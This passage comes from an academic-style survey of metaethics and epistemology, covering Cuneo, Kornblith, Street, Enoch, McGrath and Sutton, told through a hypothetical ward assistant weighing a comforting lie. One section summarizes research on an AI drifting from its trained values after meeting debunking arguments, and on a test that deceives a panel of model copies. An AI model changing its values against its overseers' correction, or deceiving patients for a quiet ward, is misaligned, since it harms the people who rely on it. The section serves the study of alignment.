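Even if an agent needs these norms to check predictions, it may not believe them. A thermostat keeps a room near 19 degrees by turning the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warm, but nobody thinks the thermostat believes the room ought to be at 19 degrees.

The assistant's way of learning could be just as simple. Let p be the probability it gives to a patient's sleeping after a false report. After each patient, let o be 1 if she slept and 0 if she didn't, and let the assistant apply the fixed rule

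p_new = p_old + α(o − p_old)

where α sets the size of the correction. If p is 0.8, α is 0.1 and the patient lies awake, the new value is 0.8 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.72. A nurse who believed that she ought to respect the evidence might have lowered her confidence by the same amount. But the program has only done some arithmetic. If the programmer had typed a minus sign in place of the plus, the program would have moved to 0.88 and carried on as smoothly as before.

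In Lewis's example, a cat comes running when she hears someone opening a can, and the contents confirm or disappoint her expectation. If the cans repeatedly contain tomatoes, she will presumably stop coming. She will have learned from evidence, though as far as anyone knows she has no view about what she ought to believe.

So the fact that an agent does what a norm requires doesn't show that it has a normative belief. One could reply that a state that never responded to evidence would not be a belief, so anything with beliefs has already adopted the norm. That may be right about the word "belief". But then, if the program's arithmetic is enough for adopting the norm, adopting it involves no thought about what one ought to do, and if the arithmetic isn't enough, the program has no beliefs of any kind.

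It also seems unavoidable that even a thoughtful agent will follow some norms without believing that it should. If it had to believe "I ought to revise when a prediction fails" before it could revise, it would need a further belief to connect that norm with the present case, then another to connect that one, and so on, so it would never revise. Lewis Carroll made a related point about logic in a dialogue of 1895.

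Lewis holds that action, unlike mere behavior, is open to criticism and can be changed on reflection. An assistant that noticed it was overreacting to single cases, gave this as a reason to change, and criticized a colleague for the same fault would look much more like something with beliefs about how to reason. This is a matter of degree, though, and a second program could adjust α by comparing past errors while only doing more arithmetic.

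### Cuneo's argument from epistemic facts

Suppose the agent does believe that it ought to follow the evidence. In *The Normative Web* (2007), the American philosopher Terence Cuneo argued that anyone who thinks such beliefs are true has to accept moral facts too. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Normative Web* gives his core argument in five lines, which are in substance these:

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
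2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.
4. If there are moral facts, moral realism is true.
5. So moral realism is true.

Epistemic facts include the fact that a certain belief is irrational, or that the evidence supports it. In 3:16 AM's *Normative Webs, Thomas Reid and Liturgy*, Cuneo explains that he means facts as realists understand them, which is why accepting line 4 requires so little. He defends line 2 by arguing that anyone who denies it has to say that no belief could be irrational or justified.

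Most of the dispute is about line 1. Arguments of this type are called *companions in guilt* arguments. As Fletcher explains in *Uneasy Companions*, they look in one area of thought for the features that make people uneasy about another. Here the feature is independence from what anyone wants. Error theorists often argue that a moral fact would have to give people reasons whatever their desires, that no fact does this, and that there are therefore no moral facts. But evidence also seems to give people reasons whatever their desires. A man who can see flames in the ward has reason to believe it is on fire, even if he doesn't care whether it is. If no fact can give reasons of this kind, nobody has such a reason to believe anything, including the error theory.

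Putnam had already extended the comparison to other familiar complaints about ethics. Cultures disagree about justice, but they also disagree about what is plausible or coherent, and no neutral method settles either dispute. Rutten (2010), in *On Cuneo's Defence of the Parity Premise*, finds Cuneo's case for line 1 intriguing but inadequate. Line 1 has to rule out every way in which epistemic facts might exist without moral ones, and at least two such ways are plausible.

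### Epistemic norms as conditional oughts

One possibility is that epistemic norms are only conditional oughts. Quine described normative epistemology in 1986 as "a branch of engineering", with truth or prediction as its goal. On this view, "proportion belief to evidence" is like "use thicker rafters where it snows". In *Epistemic Normativity* (1993), Kornblith broadly agreed but asked why truth should be the goal.

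He first rejected an answer he found in Alvin Goldman's work. On that answer, "justified" is a term of approval that, by its meaning, applies roughly to beliefs formed by processes that tend to produce true ones. Stephen Stich had pointed out that another culture might have a term of approval for quite different beliefs. Learning what our own word means gives us no reason to prefer our standards to theirs.

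Stich wanted to judge a way of thinking by how well it serves whatever the thinker values, such as health, happiness or the welfare of her children. Kornblith replied with the example of a woman choosing between two toasters. She works out what would follow from buying each, decides how much she values those results, and calculates which one to buy. Suppose she cares only about happiness and her mind produces whatever beliefs would make her happiest. She will then reach the conclusion about the toasters that she would be happiest to believe, so she may well buy the worse one and do badly even by her own standard.

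Anyone who cares about anything therefore has a reason to want accurate beliefs. Kornblith's norm depends on having some goal, but it applies to everyone because everyone has goals. He allowed that other things matter too, such as speed, because even a perfectly accurate answer is of little value if it comes too late to use. He was not hostile to a stronger norm that required people to value truth for its own sake, but he couldn't see how to make sense of one.

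This account should suit an agent that trusts only predictions it can check. The agent can test whether accurate forecasts lead to better nights on the ward without assuming any unconditional norm. If the account is right, line 1 of Cuneo's argument is false, because evidence could support beliefs even if there were no unconditional norms.

Thomas Kelly objected in 2003 that people have reasons to believe things they have no interest in knowing. Nobody on the ward cares whether the number of ceiling tiles is odd or even, but if the assistant happens to see a plan that shows 412 tiles, it has excellent reason to believe the number is even, and it would be irrational to believe it is odd. Someone who would rather not know how a film ends has just as much reason to believe a friend who gives the ending away.

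Instrumentalists can answer that a rule for forming beliefs can serve our goals even if some of the beliefs it produces do not. Lockard, in *Epistemic instrumentalism*, agrees with the general thrust of Kelly's objections but complains that Kelly did not distinguish different forms of the view. On one form, a belief is rational if the believer reached it by rules that promote ends such as believing truths. The belief about the tiles is then rational because following the evidence is a good rule. This answer helps, particularly because an agent can rarely tell in advance which facts it will need. But an agent can safely assume that some facts are useless, and a rule of following the evidence except about ceiling tiles would serve the assistant's goals just as well. Anyone who thinks this rule is mistaken is judging it by more than its usefulness.

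*Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* draws a distinction that helps here, between caring about good beliefs in general and having a reason for a particular belief. The toaster example explains why a person should want a mind that finds out truths, but it is less clear that it explains why the plan is a reason to believe that the number of tiles is even. *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts* drops the appeal to desire and still treats epistemic norms as natural. If that approach works, Kelly's objection defeats Kornblith's account without making epistemic norms mysterious again.

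### Attempts to break the parallel

The other candidate, which Chris Heathwood proposed in 2009, doesn't depend on desires. He suggested that having an epistemic reason to believe something may simply be having evidence that makes it likely. Moore's kind of question doesn't seem open here. If a doctor grants that the scan makes a tumour very likely, and then asks whether she has any evidence-based reason to believe there is one, she seems not to understand what she is saying. Whether a harmful lie is wrong, however, remains an open question. So epistemic facts might reduce to facts about probability while moral facts don't reduce to anything of that kind.

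This is probably the most serious threat to line 1, though it still involves norms. How likely a tumour is, given the evidence, depends on the probabilities one starts from. If some starting points are unreasonable, that seems to be a further epistemic fact. Stich's challenge to Goldman also applies again, since one can ask why anybody should believe what is likely.

Christopher Cowie's *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work* (2014) argues that the two main premises are in tension. Roughly, line 2 is attractive because evidence obviously supports some beliefs better than others. But to be like moral facts, epistemic facts have to give reasons whatever one's aims, and it is not obvious that there are any facts of that kind. The more a defender of the argument makes epistemic facts resemble moral ones, the more an error theorist can doubt them on the same grounds.

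Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, replies that we can't coherently deny epistemic reasons of the strong kind. He compares the denial with Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "it is raining but I don't believe it". Something is certainly wrong when a doctor says "the scan shows a tumour, but whether I have any reason to believe in one depends on what I want". But the remark about rain can be true, as critics of Blackburn pointed out in another context. To answer Cowie fully, Campbell has to show that the doctor's remark is false as well as absurd. Lewis's argument against the sceptic had the same problem.

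### Whether a track record can support the rule

If a checking agent ignores these disputes and defends its method by pointing to its results, it relies on the method it is defending. Suppose that over a year the assistant uses past cases to make 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts, and 900 come true. It concludes that the method will keep working, but that conclusion is itself a forecast based on past cases. Hume raised this difficulty for all reasoning from experience.

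Philosophers call such an argument *rule-circular*. It relies on the rule it is meant to support, although its conclusion is not among its premises. Bad rules can also be supported this way. A counter-inductive agent, for example, expects that whatever has usually happened will not happen next time. It would make the opposite forecast in every case and get 900 wrong. Because its method had usually failed, its own rule would tell it to expect the method to succeed from now on.

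Passing still has some value, because an agent that reasons from experience could have failed. If only 500 of the assistant's forecasts had come true, the agent's own method would have led it to stop trusting that method on that subject. Putnam thought a good theory of the world should explain how we can know it, for instance by explaining how our eyes work and why careful experiments exclude error. The Guru's theory can't do this. But consistency between a theory and how we know it will not persuade anyone who doubts that experience is a guide to anything.

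Reichenbach tried to defend induction without assuming that it works. Suppose the assistant wants to find the long-run proportion of patients who sleep after a false report. It has seen n patients, of whom m slept, and it estimates the proportion as m/n. If there is a limit p toward which the proportion settles, then for any margin ε, however small, there is a number N such that

|m/n − p| < ε for every n > N

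This is what "limit" means. If there is no limit, no method will find one. So if the assistant wants to find the limit, it loses nothing by using induction. This is another conditional ought, and it is not circular.

The same defence applies to infinitely many other rules. The estimate (m + 50)/(n + 100) has the same limit as m/n, but after seven of ten patients have slept, it gives about 0.52, while m/n gives 0.70. Nobody knows how large N is either, so the defence doesn't show that either estimate will be accurate within the week the patient is on the ward.

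The checking rule is harder to support in this way than induction because it is about which claims to leave out. A hospital could compare an assistant that relies only on what it can check with one that also trusts rumors, and would probably find that the first makes fewer mistakes. But the hospital can count mistakes only among claims whose truth it can find out, so the comparison gives no information about claims that nobody can test, such as what a patient dreamt twenty years ago. If "the assistant owes the patient honesty" is such a claim, no record of successful forecasts, however long, is evidence that the assistant does better by leaving it out.

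### From evidence to honesty

Putnam wrote that science's dependence on values does not show that ethical values are objective, but that it does undercut one argument against their objectivity. That argument holds that ethical values can't be objective because they are disputed, lack a settled method and guide action, but the standards of good science share those features. Bergström (2002), in *Putnam on the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, rejects even the premise that facts presuppose values, along with Putnam's claim that we need criteria of rational acceptability "to even have an empirical world". There is a good case for separating what we need in order to discover a fact from what the fact itself depends on. The assistant may need standards to find out whether the patient is asleep, but the patient's being asleep doesn't depend on those standards.

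The modest conclusion removes one of a checking agent's grounds for dismissing moral beliefs. If the agent holds that it ought to follow evidence regardless of what it wants, it can't reject "it would be wrong to deceive her" merely because no prediction verifies an unconditional ought, though it could reject the claim for another reason. Cuneo's argument, if sound, establishes that there are moral facts but doesn't identify any. An assistant could accept all five lines and still not know whether the comforting lie was forbidden or required.

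If Kornblith is right instead, extending his argument to morality would require showing that being moral helps people get whatever they happen to want. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* recalls Glaucon's challenge to Socrates, in Plato's *Republic*, to show that justice benefits the just person, and notes that Glaucon might win. The toaster example gives each of us a reason to want our own beliefs to be true, but no reason to want other people's to be. For example, an assistant that wants a quiet ward has good reason to find out how ill a patient is, but may have equally good reason to tell her she is well when she isn't.

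## Moral facts without observable effects, 1980s to the present

### Why moral facts might cause nothing

The naturalists who answered Harman looked for things that moral facts cause. Derek Parfit, T. M. Scanlon, Russ Shafer-Landau and David Enoch defend moral realism without looking for such effects, because they think moral facts need not cause anything. Philosophers call them non-naturalists, although Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, notes that many of them might resist the label because it suggests mysterious extra properties. According to Sepielli's review of Enoch's 2011 book *Taking Morality Seriously*, this kind of realism has made such a comeback that it may be the majority view among normative theorists.

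Scanlon's account of reasons helps explain why some philosophers aren't worried that moral facts lack observable effects. He treats a reason as a fact that counts in favor of an act for someone in a particular situation. A patient's request for the truth is a fact with many effects, such as her lying awake waiting for an answer. It is a further claim that her request counts in favor of telling her. The role of that claim is to guide decisions, which it can do without explaining any event. Few people doubt that seven is prime, even though numbers don't cause anything either.

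If this is right, the assistant will never make an observation that only the wrongness of a lie could explain. It would need some other source of moral belief, and non-naturalists have proposed several.

### Intuition and reflective equilibrium

Shafer-Landau argued in 2003 that some moral claims are self-evident, meaning that anyone who properly understands and attentively considers them has enough justification to believe them. One of his examples is that it is wrong, other things being equal, to take pleasure in another person's pain. A self-evident claim need not be obvious, and some people may reject it.

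The assistant could test how well it carries out most of this procedure. It can check whether it understands a claim by applying it to new cases. It can also reword the question or reorder the examples, and if its verdict on the comforting lie changes, it has good evidence that the verdict is unreliable. But a callous agent's verdicts might be just as steady. There is no test for the last step, from "this seems true however I look at it" to "this is true", which was Ayer's complaint about intuition.

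*Reflective equilibrium*, a method that John Rawls named, relies less on any single intuition. Applied to the ward, it goes roughly like this:

1. Collect the moral judgments that seem most secure, such as "it was wrong to tell Mr A that his scan was clear".
2. Look for principles that would account for them, such as "never deceive a patient".
3. Where a principle conflicts with a judgment, perhaps about a patient who begged not to know, give up whichever seems less credible.
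4. Repeat until the principles, the judgments and the known facts fit together.

Scanlon has called this the only defensible method. A checking agent could accept much of it, since it can test the factual beliefs by experience and use logic to check whether all the beliefs are consistent. But it has no comparable way to decide what to give up at step 3. Physicists also adjust many beliefs at once, as Quine pointed out, but they keep making new observations whose results their theory does not determine. In ethics, as Street puts it, we can test our value judgments only for consistency with each other and with the facts.

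### Enoch's argument from deliberation

Enoch accepts that we don't need moral truths to explain anything, but argues in *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* that we need them to deliberate. Someone deciding whether to tell a patient bad news is trying to find out which choice is better supported by reasons. If she became convinced that there was no answer to find, she could still pick an option, as people pick one of two identical tins of soup, but there would be little point in agonising over it.

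Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, sets out the argument in these steps, slightly simplified here:

1. If we need something for a project that we cannot rationally give up, we are justified in believing that it exists.
2. Deliberation is a project of this kind.
3. We need irreducibly normative truths for deliberation.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

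Enoch compares line 4 to believing in electrons on the grounds that our best explanations need them. He supports line 1 with the principle that if we can't rationally give up a project, and only one method offers any chance of success, we may rely on that method without first proving that it works. This resembles Reichenbach's defence of induction.

Worsnip grants the principle but denies that it supports line 1 in the case of deliberation. Explaining things involves constantly inferring that the best explanation is true, so people who explain things can't do without that method. But nobody decides what to do by reasoning "deliberation presupposes normative truths, so there are some". That inference belongs to philosophy, which we could give up. A simpler worry is that deliberation may require us to believe that we have free will, and we may not have it. *In Defense of Deliberative Indispensability*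 (Lutz 2021) replies that the existing criticisms miss the core of Enoch's argument, which Lutz thinks is much stronger than the critics allow.

A checking agent could investigate line 3 partly by studying how people make decisions and how it makes its own. It might learn that it scores each option and picks the one with the highest score, without asking what it ought to do. Enoch's argument would then give it no reason to believe in normative truths unless it ought to deliberate, which is a normative claim it has not yet accepted. Like Cuneo's argument, Enoch's leaves open what the normative truths are.

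### What a proof checks

Mathematics seems to be a better model of knowledge without observation, because mathematicians can check a theorem's proof. James Rachels wrote that morality has no such method. Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology: The Mathematics Analogy*, answers that a proof shows only that the theorem is true if the axioms are. One could do the same in morality by taking some moral claims as axioms and deriving others.

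Some axioms of mathematics are not obvious. The axiom of replacement in set theory states, roughly, that if we replace each member of a set according to a definable rule, the results also form a set. According to Clarke-Doane, mathematicians find this axiom plausible because it lets them prove other things they find plausible, which is another example of reflective equilibrium. A few distinguished mathematicians have rejected much more basic principles, including Edward Nelson, who rejected the axiom that every natural number has a successor.

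Computer proof checking makes the division between proofs and axioms clear. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that uses AI to translate economic theory into Lean, describes a statement that passes Lean's check as correct "up to its assumed premises". *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) applies Lean and a second system to Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, and records which postulates each proof uses. An atheist can accept all of these proofs as valid and still reject a postulate.

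Philosophers and computer scientists have built moral counterparts. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in 1978 that every agent must, on pain of contradiction, respect the freedom and well-being of others. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes how David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller checked his argument by computer. Its main steps are in substance these:

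1. I act for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. So every agent that acts for purposes has the same right.

The software found some minor faults, which the researchers repaired, and it then verified the argument. But the formal version adds the axiom that whatever acts for purposes does so essentially. Critics have long objected to the inference from needing something to having a right to it. Software can verify that inference only if the definitions and axioms permit it, so the dispute is now about whether to accept them.

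*Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) contains another machine-checked proof that is directly relevant to the patient. It derives a prohibition on lying from a formal version of Kant's ethics, a definition of lying, and the assumption that there is a convention of trust. The assistant could test that assumption by finding out whether patients generally believe what the staff tell them, but it could not test Kant's principle this way.

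Checking can still expose mistakes. The same 2019 work describes a set of data-protection rules: process personal data lawfully, erase data processed unlawfully, and keep data processed lawfully. When the researchers added that someone had processed Peter's data unlawfully, the rules contradicted one another in a standard logic of obligation. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the software proved that someone ought to kill Mary. The proof failed in a logic designed to handle broken rules. A contradiction is therefore rather like a failed prediction, because it shows that something is wrong but not what.

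Somebody also has to translate the moral problem into formulas. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model extracts dilemmas from a text and encodes them for a logic program. The model is instructed to make the competing duties mutually exclusive where possible, so if the program reports that two duties conflict, the conflict may come from the text or from the encoding. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), which uses Lean for a theory of authorization, describes formal verification as "internal assurance, not external validation".

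### Where mathematics and morality differ

Physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so mathematics may have some support from observation that Harman thought morality lacks. Clarke-Doane accepts that some mathematical claims may therefore have better empirical support than any moral claim has. But science can probably do without the axiom of replacement and much else that mathematicians believe. An agent that accepted only the mathematics it needed for its predictions would keep arithmetic but might lose much of set theory.

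The contrast between mathematical and practical questions matters more on the ward. Euclid's parallel postulate implies that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point not on that line. Mathematicians study geometries in which this holds and others in which it fails, and as pure mathematics neither kind is mistaken. *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (Clarke-Doane, 2024) suggests that many mathematical disagreements are like this, whereas practical questions need a single answer. The assistant can study two systems of ethics that disagree about telling the patient, but it still has to either tell her or not.

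He goes further in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026). Suppose the assistant knows that it ought to tell the truth, and also that it "ought-twin" to lie, where "ought-twin" stands for a different standard. It still has to decide which fact to act on. Replying that it *ought* to do what it ought to do doesn't help, because it also ought-twin to do what it ought-twin to do. He concludes that only a commitment or intention can settle what to do, not another fact. Many realists will find this hard to accept, since they would say that anyone who knows what she ought to do has no practical question left. But a checking agent cannot cite any prediction on which the two standards differ.

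### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Reflective equilibrium starts from judgments an agent already has, and Street argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on ours. A creature that took danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. Selection mostly shaped basic tendencies, such as a pull toward feeding one's young, and our considered judgments grew out of these. If we had evolved more like lions, males might sometimes feel that they should kill another male's offspring, and our ethics would probably look very different.

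A realist, who believes in moral truths that are independent of all our attitudes, has to say how natural selection is related to those truths. If there is no relation, selection has pushed our values around as wind and tides push a boat, and our values could match the truths only by luck, just as the boat could drift to Bermuda only by luck. Street argues that reflection can't fix this, because we use some of our values to assess the others, and selection shaped them all.

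The realist can say instead that selection favored ancestors who could recognize moral truths. Street calls this the *tracking account* and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. On the rival *adaptive link account*, value judgments helped our ancestors by connecting situations with useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who believed they should care for their children had more surviving children because of that care, whether or not the belief was true.

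Street thinks the adaptive link account is clearly better. It is simpler because it does not mention moral truths. It is also clearer, since we can see why an animal needs to notice a predator but not why it would need to notice a non-natural truth, which cannot physically harm it. And it explains tendencies that many of us now reject, such as favoring our own group, which could hardly have evolved because it is right. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation fail.

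Realists may consider pain their strongest example, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks. Street replies that this depends on what they mean by pain. If they mean a sensation that someone could enjoy, perhaps after taking a strange drug, it is not clear that it must be bad for that person. If a sensation counts as pain partly because the person dislikes it, its badness depends on an attitude. One could object that dislike is a feeling, and that realists meant only that value is independent of our opinions.

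### Third-factor replies

Enoch has replied that our moral beliefs could be largely true even if neither selection nor anything else detected moral truths. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favored creatures whose values helped them survive, so it tended to make them believe that things that promote survival are good. If survival is good, many of those beliefs are true. The value of survival is a "third factor", connected to both our moral beliefs and the moral truths.

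Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, bases a similar reply on the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If the claim is true, selection led us toward the truth by making us value pleasure and avoid pain. If it is false, our values are badly mistaken, and the realist can accept the sceptical result. He argues that the dilemma doesn't add to the realist's worries in either case.

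Street answers that these replies assume a value judgment of the kind in dispute. Realists can say that an agent likewise relies on experience when it cites its past forecasts to defend its method. But those forecasts could have failed, and it is hard to see how a third-factor explanation could. Creatures that evolved to value suffering could assume that suffering is good, note that selection made them approve of it, and conclude that selection had led them to the truth. An agent that found their explanation as neat as ours would have no reason to prefer ours.

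The challenge may also apply beyond ethics. In *Morality and Mathematics: The Evolutionary Challenge*, Clarke-Doane argues that anyone who gives up moral realism because of it is under pressure to give up mathematical realism too.

### Constructivism and an agent whose values came from training

Street avoids the dilemma by denying that moral truths are independent of us. On the *constructivist* view she sketches, a consideration is a reason for an agent if the agent would judge it to be one in reflective equilibrium. Truths about value then depend on our values, so it is no coincidence that the two fit. People can still make mistakes. Someone who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if that judgment would not survive a careful comparison with their other values.

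Street points out that any good causal explanation of our values, evolutionary or not, raises the same dilemma. It therefore also applies to an artificial assistant whose values came from training. Training differs from natural selection in that trainers may reward honesty because they think it is right. The assistant's values would then track its trainers' judgments, but a realist would still have to explain why those judgments are correct.

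Constructivism suits a checking agent better. If training has given the assistant evaluative attitudes, it can study its own choices, look for conflicts among them, and find out which attitudes it keeps when it is better informed. Suppose it values both quiet nights and patients' control over their own treatment. It learns that the comforting lie would take away a decision this patient cared about, and on reflection it concludes that it was wrong to favor the lie. On a constructivist view, the assistant would have discovered a normative truth.

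But it would be true for that assistant, and not necessarily for others. A second assistant, trained to value only quiet nights, might have no conflicts to discover, and on this view it would have no reason of its own to be honest. Street has accepted this consequence for human beings, allowing that a perfectly consistent Caligula who wanted above all to make others suffer would have reason to do it. The hospital could still have excellent reasons of its own to switch off or retrain the second assistant, but retraining would change what was true for that assistant rather than correct an error.

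If Gewirth's argument were sound, it would remove this difference between the assistants, because both act for purposes. *Safety without alignment* (2023) proposes relying on the argument because, if we accept it, its principle binds any artificial general intelligence as well as any human. But an agent that broke the principle would only be inconsistent, and it might still act effectively.

### Debunking arguments and AI alignment

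Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask what arguments like Street's mean for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on appropriate values. They begin with a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief may still be true, but the person is no longer justified in holding it. According to debunking arguments, learning that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs removes our justification for them in the same way.

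Such arguments could undermine designers' confidence that they know which values to aim for. They could also give designers reason to aim for different values. If we favor our own species only because of ancient tribal instincts, for example, designers might have to give more weight to animals, and perhaps to AI systems. But Dale and Saad explore in most detail the danger that a well-behaved system will encounter a debunking argument and change its values. It would know that humans chose those values, and that humans often influence one another for reasons unrelated to truth.

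Hiding the arguments from the system would probably not work, because their premises are scattered through enormous amounts of text. A capable system might notice the gap, guess that someone had hidden the arguments because they justified a change of values, and change its values for that reason. Training it to accept every debunking argument would be worse. Dale and Saad recommend systems that err on the side of changing their values too little and that let human overseers correct them, since a wrong change in a powerful system could be catastrophic.

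Dale and Saad also suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which acts only when most or all of its members agree. In their example, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a deontologist (who holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results) and a defender of common-sense morality. The three read invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how we evolved, then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. They don't know that the person is imaginary. One vote against prevents the killing. Dale and Saad propose this as a test and report no results. Three copies of one model may share blind spots, and doing nothing is not always safe on the ward, because a patient who gets no answer may also lose the time she needed.

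### Moral testimony and the calibration of experts

An agent that doubts its own moral judgment could ask someone with better judgment. The American philosopher Sarah McGrath has examined whether this is possible. She observed, in a passage that Clarke-Doane quotes, that experience "does not appear to play an evidential role in our moral knowledge". But in her 2019 book *Moral Knowledge* she concluded that people can gain moral knowledge in any of the ways they gain ordinary empirical knowledge, including from other people's opinions. If the assistant has good reason to think that a certain nurse is wise, and then hears her condemn comforting lies, it has observed something that supports a moral view.

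It is hard to tell who is wise. McGrath has pointed out that we lack the kind of independent check on moral experts that we have on many other experts. A hospital, for example, can compare a radiologist's readings with later biopsies.

Suppose the assistant thinks the lie is as likely to be wrong as not, and an adviser then says it is wrong. If the adviser gives the correct verdict with probability r, the assistant should now believe that the lie is wrong with probability r. The assistant can estimate r for a radiologist by counting correct diagnoses, but it has no way to count a moral adviser's correct verdicts. It might therefore consider r = 0.9 and r = 0.1 equally likely. These average to 0.5, so after hearing the verdict the assistant should still give the lie a 0.5 probability of being wrong.

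One secure moral belief would make a large difference. Suppose the assistant is certain that frightening patients for fun is wrong, and the adviser agrees. If the adviser is equally reliable on all moral questions, the probability that r is 0.9 becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and the adviser's verdict on the lie is correct with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But this check is not independent, because the assistant has judged the adviser by its own moral belief. An assistant that was certain that only disobedience is wrong would learn, by the same calculation, to trust advisers who shared its mistake.

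The British philosopher Alison Hills has different reasons for distrusting moral testimony. In a 2009 article she describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat. A reliable friend tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong, and she believes her. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to work out what to think about similar cases. Hills thinks people need this understanding to do the right thing for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others.

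This worry would remain even if we could identify perfect moral experts, so it is not about checking. It also leads to different advice. Hills wants people to think moral questions through for themselves, perhaps with help from others, but a strict checking agent cannot rely on its own moral judgment either, since that is as untested as the adviser's.

A ban on unchecked testimony therefore probably hinders such an agent more in ethics than elsewhere. The agent can test medical sources and then rely on the good ones, even for claims it will never check itself, but it has to accept some moral belief before it can test a moral source. Hills could reply that a moral belief accepted on testimony is worth less than a medical one, because it comes without understanding. That may be true for an adult who could have worked out the answer, but the patient is better off with an assistant that copies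 a good nurse than with one that reasons badly on its own. Children accept much of what their parents tell them about right and wrong long before they can judge any of it, and an agent under a strict ban could not start that way.

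## Knowledge as prediction in reinforcement learning, 2001 to 2025

### Sutton's verification principle

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of *reinforcement learning*, wanted machines to rely only on what they could check, for reasons of maintenance rather than ethics. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much *reward* as it can, where reward is a number it receives as it acts. Sutton noticed that people who type facts into a machine also have to find and correct the errors, which limits the machine's knowledge to what those people can keep track of. His Verification Principle of November 2001 therefore holds that an AI can build up and maintain knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself".

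Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, partly met this standard. It searched ahead and judged each move by the positions it led to, so it could tell good moves from bad ones without anyone's advice. But people had tuned its formula for scoring positions, and it had no way to test that formula. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, did better because it improved its own scoring formula. Sutton contrasted both programs with large databases of common sense, which contain sentences such as "birds have wings". A program that has never observed a bird can't discover exceptions to this claim or notice a typing error in it.

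A camera alone would not let the program check its own knowledge. In a note written the day before, Sutton (2001) imagined a robot with a visual chair detector. The detector connects the word "chair" to the world, but the robot still needs people to tell it when it mistakes something else for a chair. If the robot can also try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded, it can correct its own idea of what is "sittable".

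The assistant on the ward could have a similar detector for wrongness, trained on cases that nurses had labelled. It would recognise most lies as wrong, but it would depend on the nurses to correct its mistakes. To correct itself, it would need a way to test whether something is wrong, just as sitting on something tests whether it is a chair. Reinforcement learning offers reward as one candidate. TD-Gammon could learn which moves were good because the rules of backgammon determine who has won, but it never had to learn whether winning was worth anything.

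### Beliefs that pay rent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and reasoning, gave people similar advice in a July 2007 essay. A later discussion post, *[SEQ RERUN] Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, summarises it. Beliefs need not be about sensations, but they should "pay rent" by leading us to expect some experiences and not others. For example, someone who knows how fast things fall can predict where the second hand of her watch will be when she hears a bowling ball land, but a student who learns that a certain novelist is a "post-utopian" may be unable to predict anything from it.

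A nurse who believes "It would be wrong to deceive her" can expect to feel guilty if she lies, so the belief seems to partly meet Yudkowsky's test, which concerns what a believer expects to experience. But by Harman's reasoning, her belief explains the guilt just as well if lying is not wrong. The belief mostly changes what she does rather than what she expects.

### General value functions

Sutton (2000) had already suggested that much of our knowledge consists of conditional predictions. A machine can check one by behaving in a certain way until some event occurs and then looking at the result, which no person needs to interpret. For example, we may know that a bus will come within the hour without knowing the minute. Similarly, the assistant may not know which day a patient will discover a lie, but it can predict that she will discover it by the time she goes home.

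Reinforcement learners already made one kind of conditional prediction. A *value function* is a learned prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, pointed out that the same mathematics works for any signal an agent can observe. They called the result a *general value function*. With a constant discount, it is

v(s) = E[C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + … | start in s and follow π]

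C₁, C₂ and so on are the values of the chosen signal, the *cumulant*, at each later step. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The policy π is the way of acting that the prediction is about, and E is the average over everything that might happen.

Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, separate the settings that define a predictive question from those that affect how the agent learns the answer. The cumulant, the discount and the policy define the question. The answer settings include the size of each correction, how far back in time a correction reaches, and the features the agent uses to describe its situation. Badly chosen answer settings tend to produce prediction errors that the agent can notice and reduce, but if a designer picks an unimportant cumulant, the agent may predict it perfectly for years.

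Sutton and colleagues tried their system on the Critterbot, a small wheeled robot with many sensors, including ones for light, heat, sound and magnetic fields. Many learners ran on it at once, each predicting the answer to its own question, such as whether the robot would soon be near an obstacle if it followed a wall to the end. Sutton and colleagues count a learner's knowledge as accurate to the extent that its predictions match the totals the robot would actually get.

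A robot can follow only one policy at a time, but it can learn about other policies from periods when its behavior happens to match them. An assistant that never lies has no such periods from which to learn what follows a lie. It can test a prediction about lying only by watching others lie or by lying itself.

### One correction in numbers

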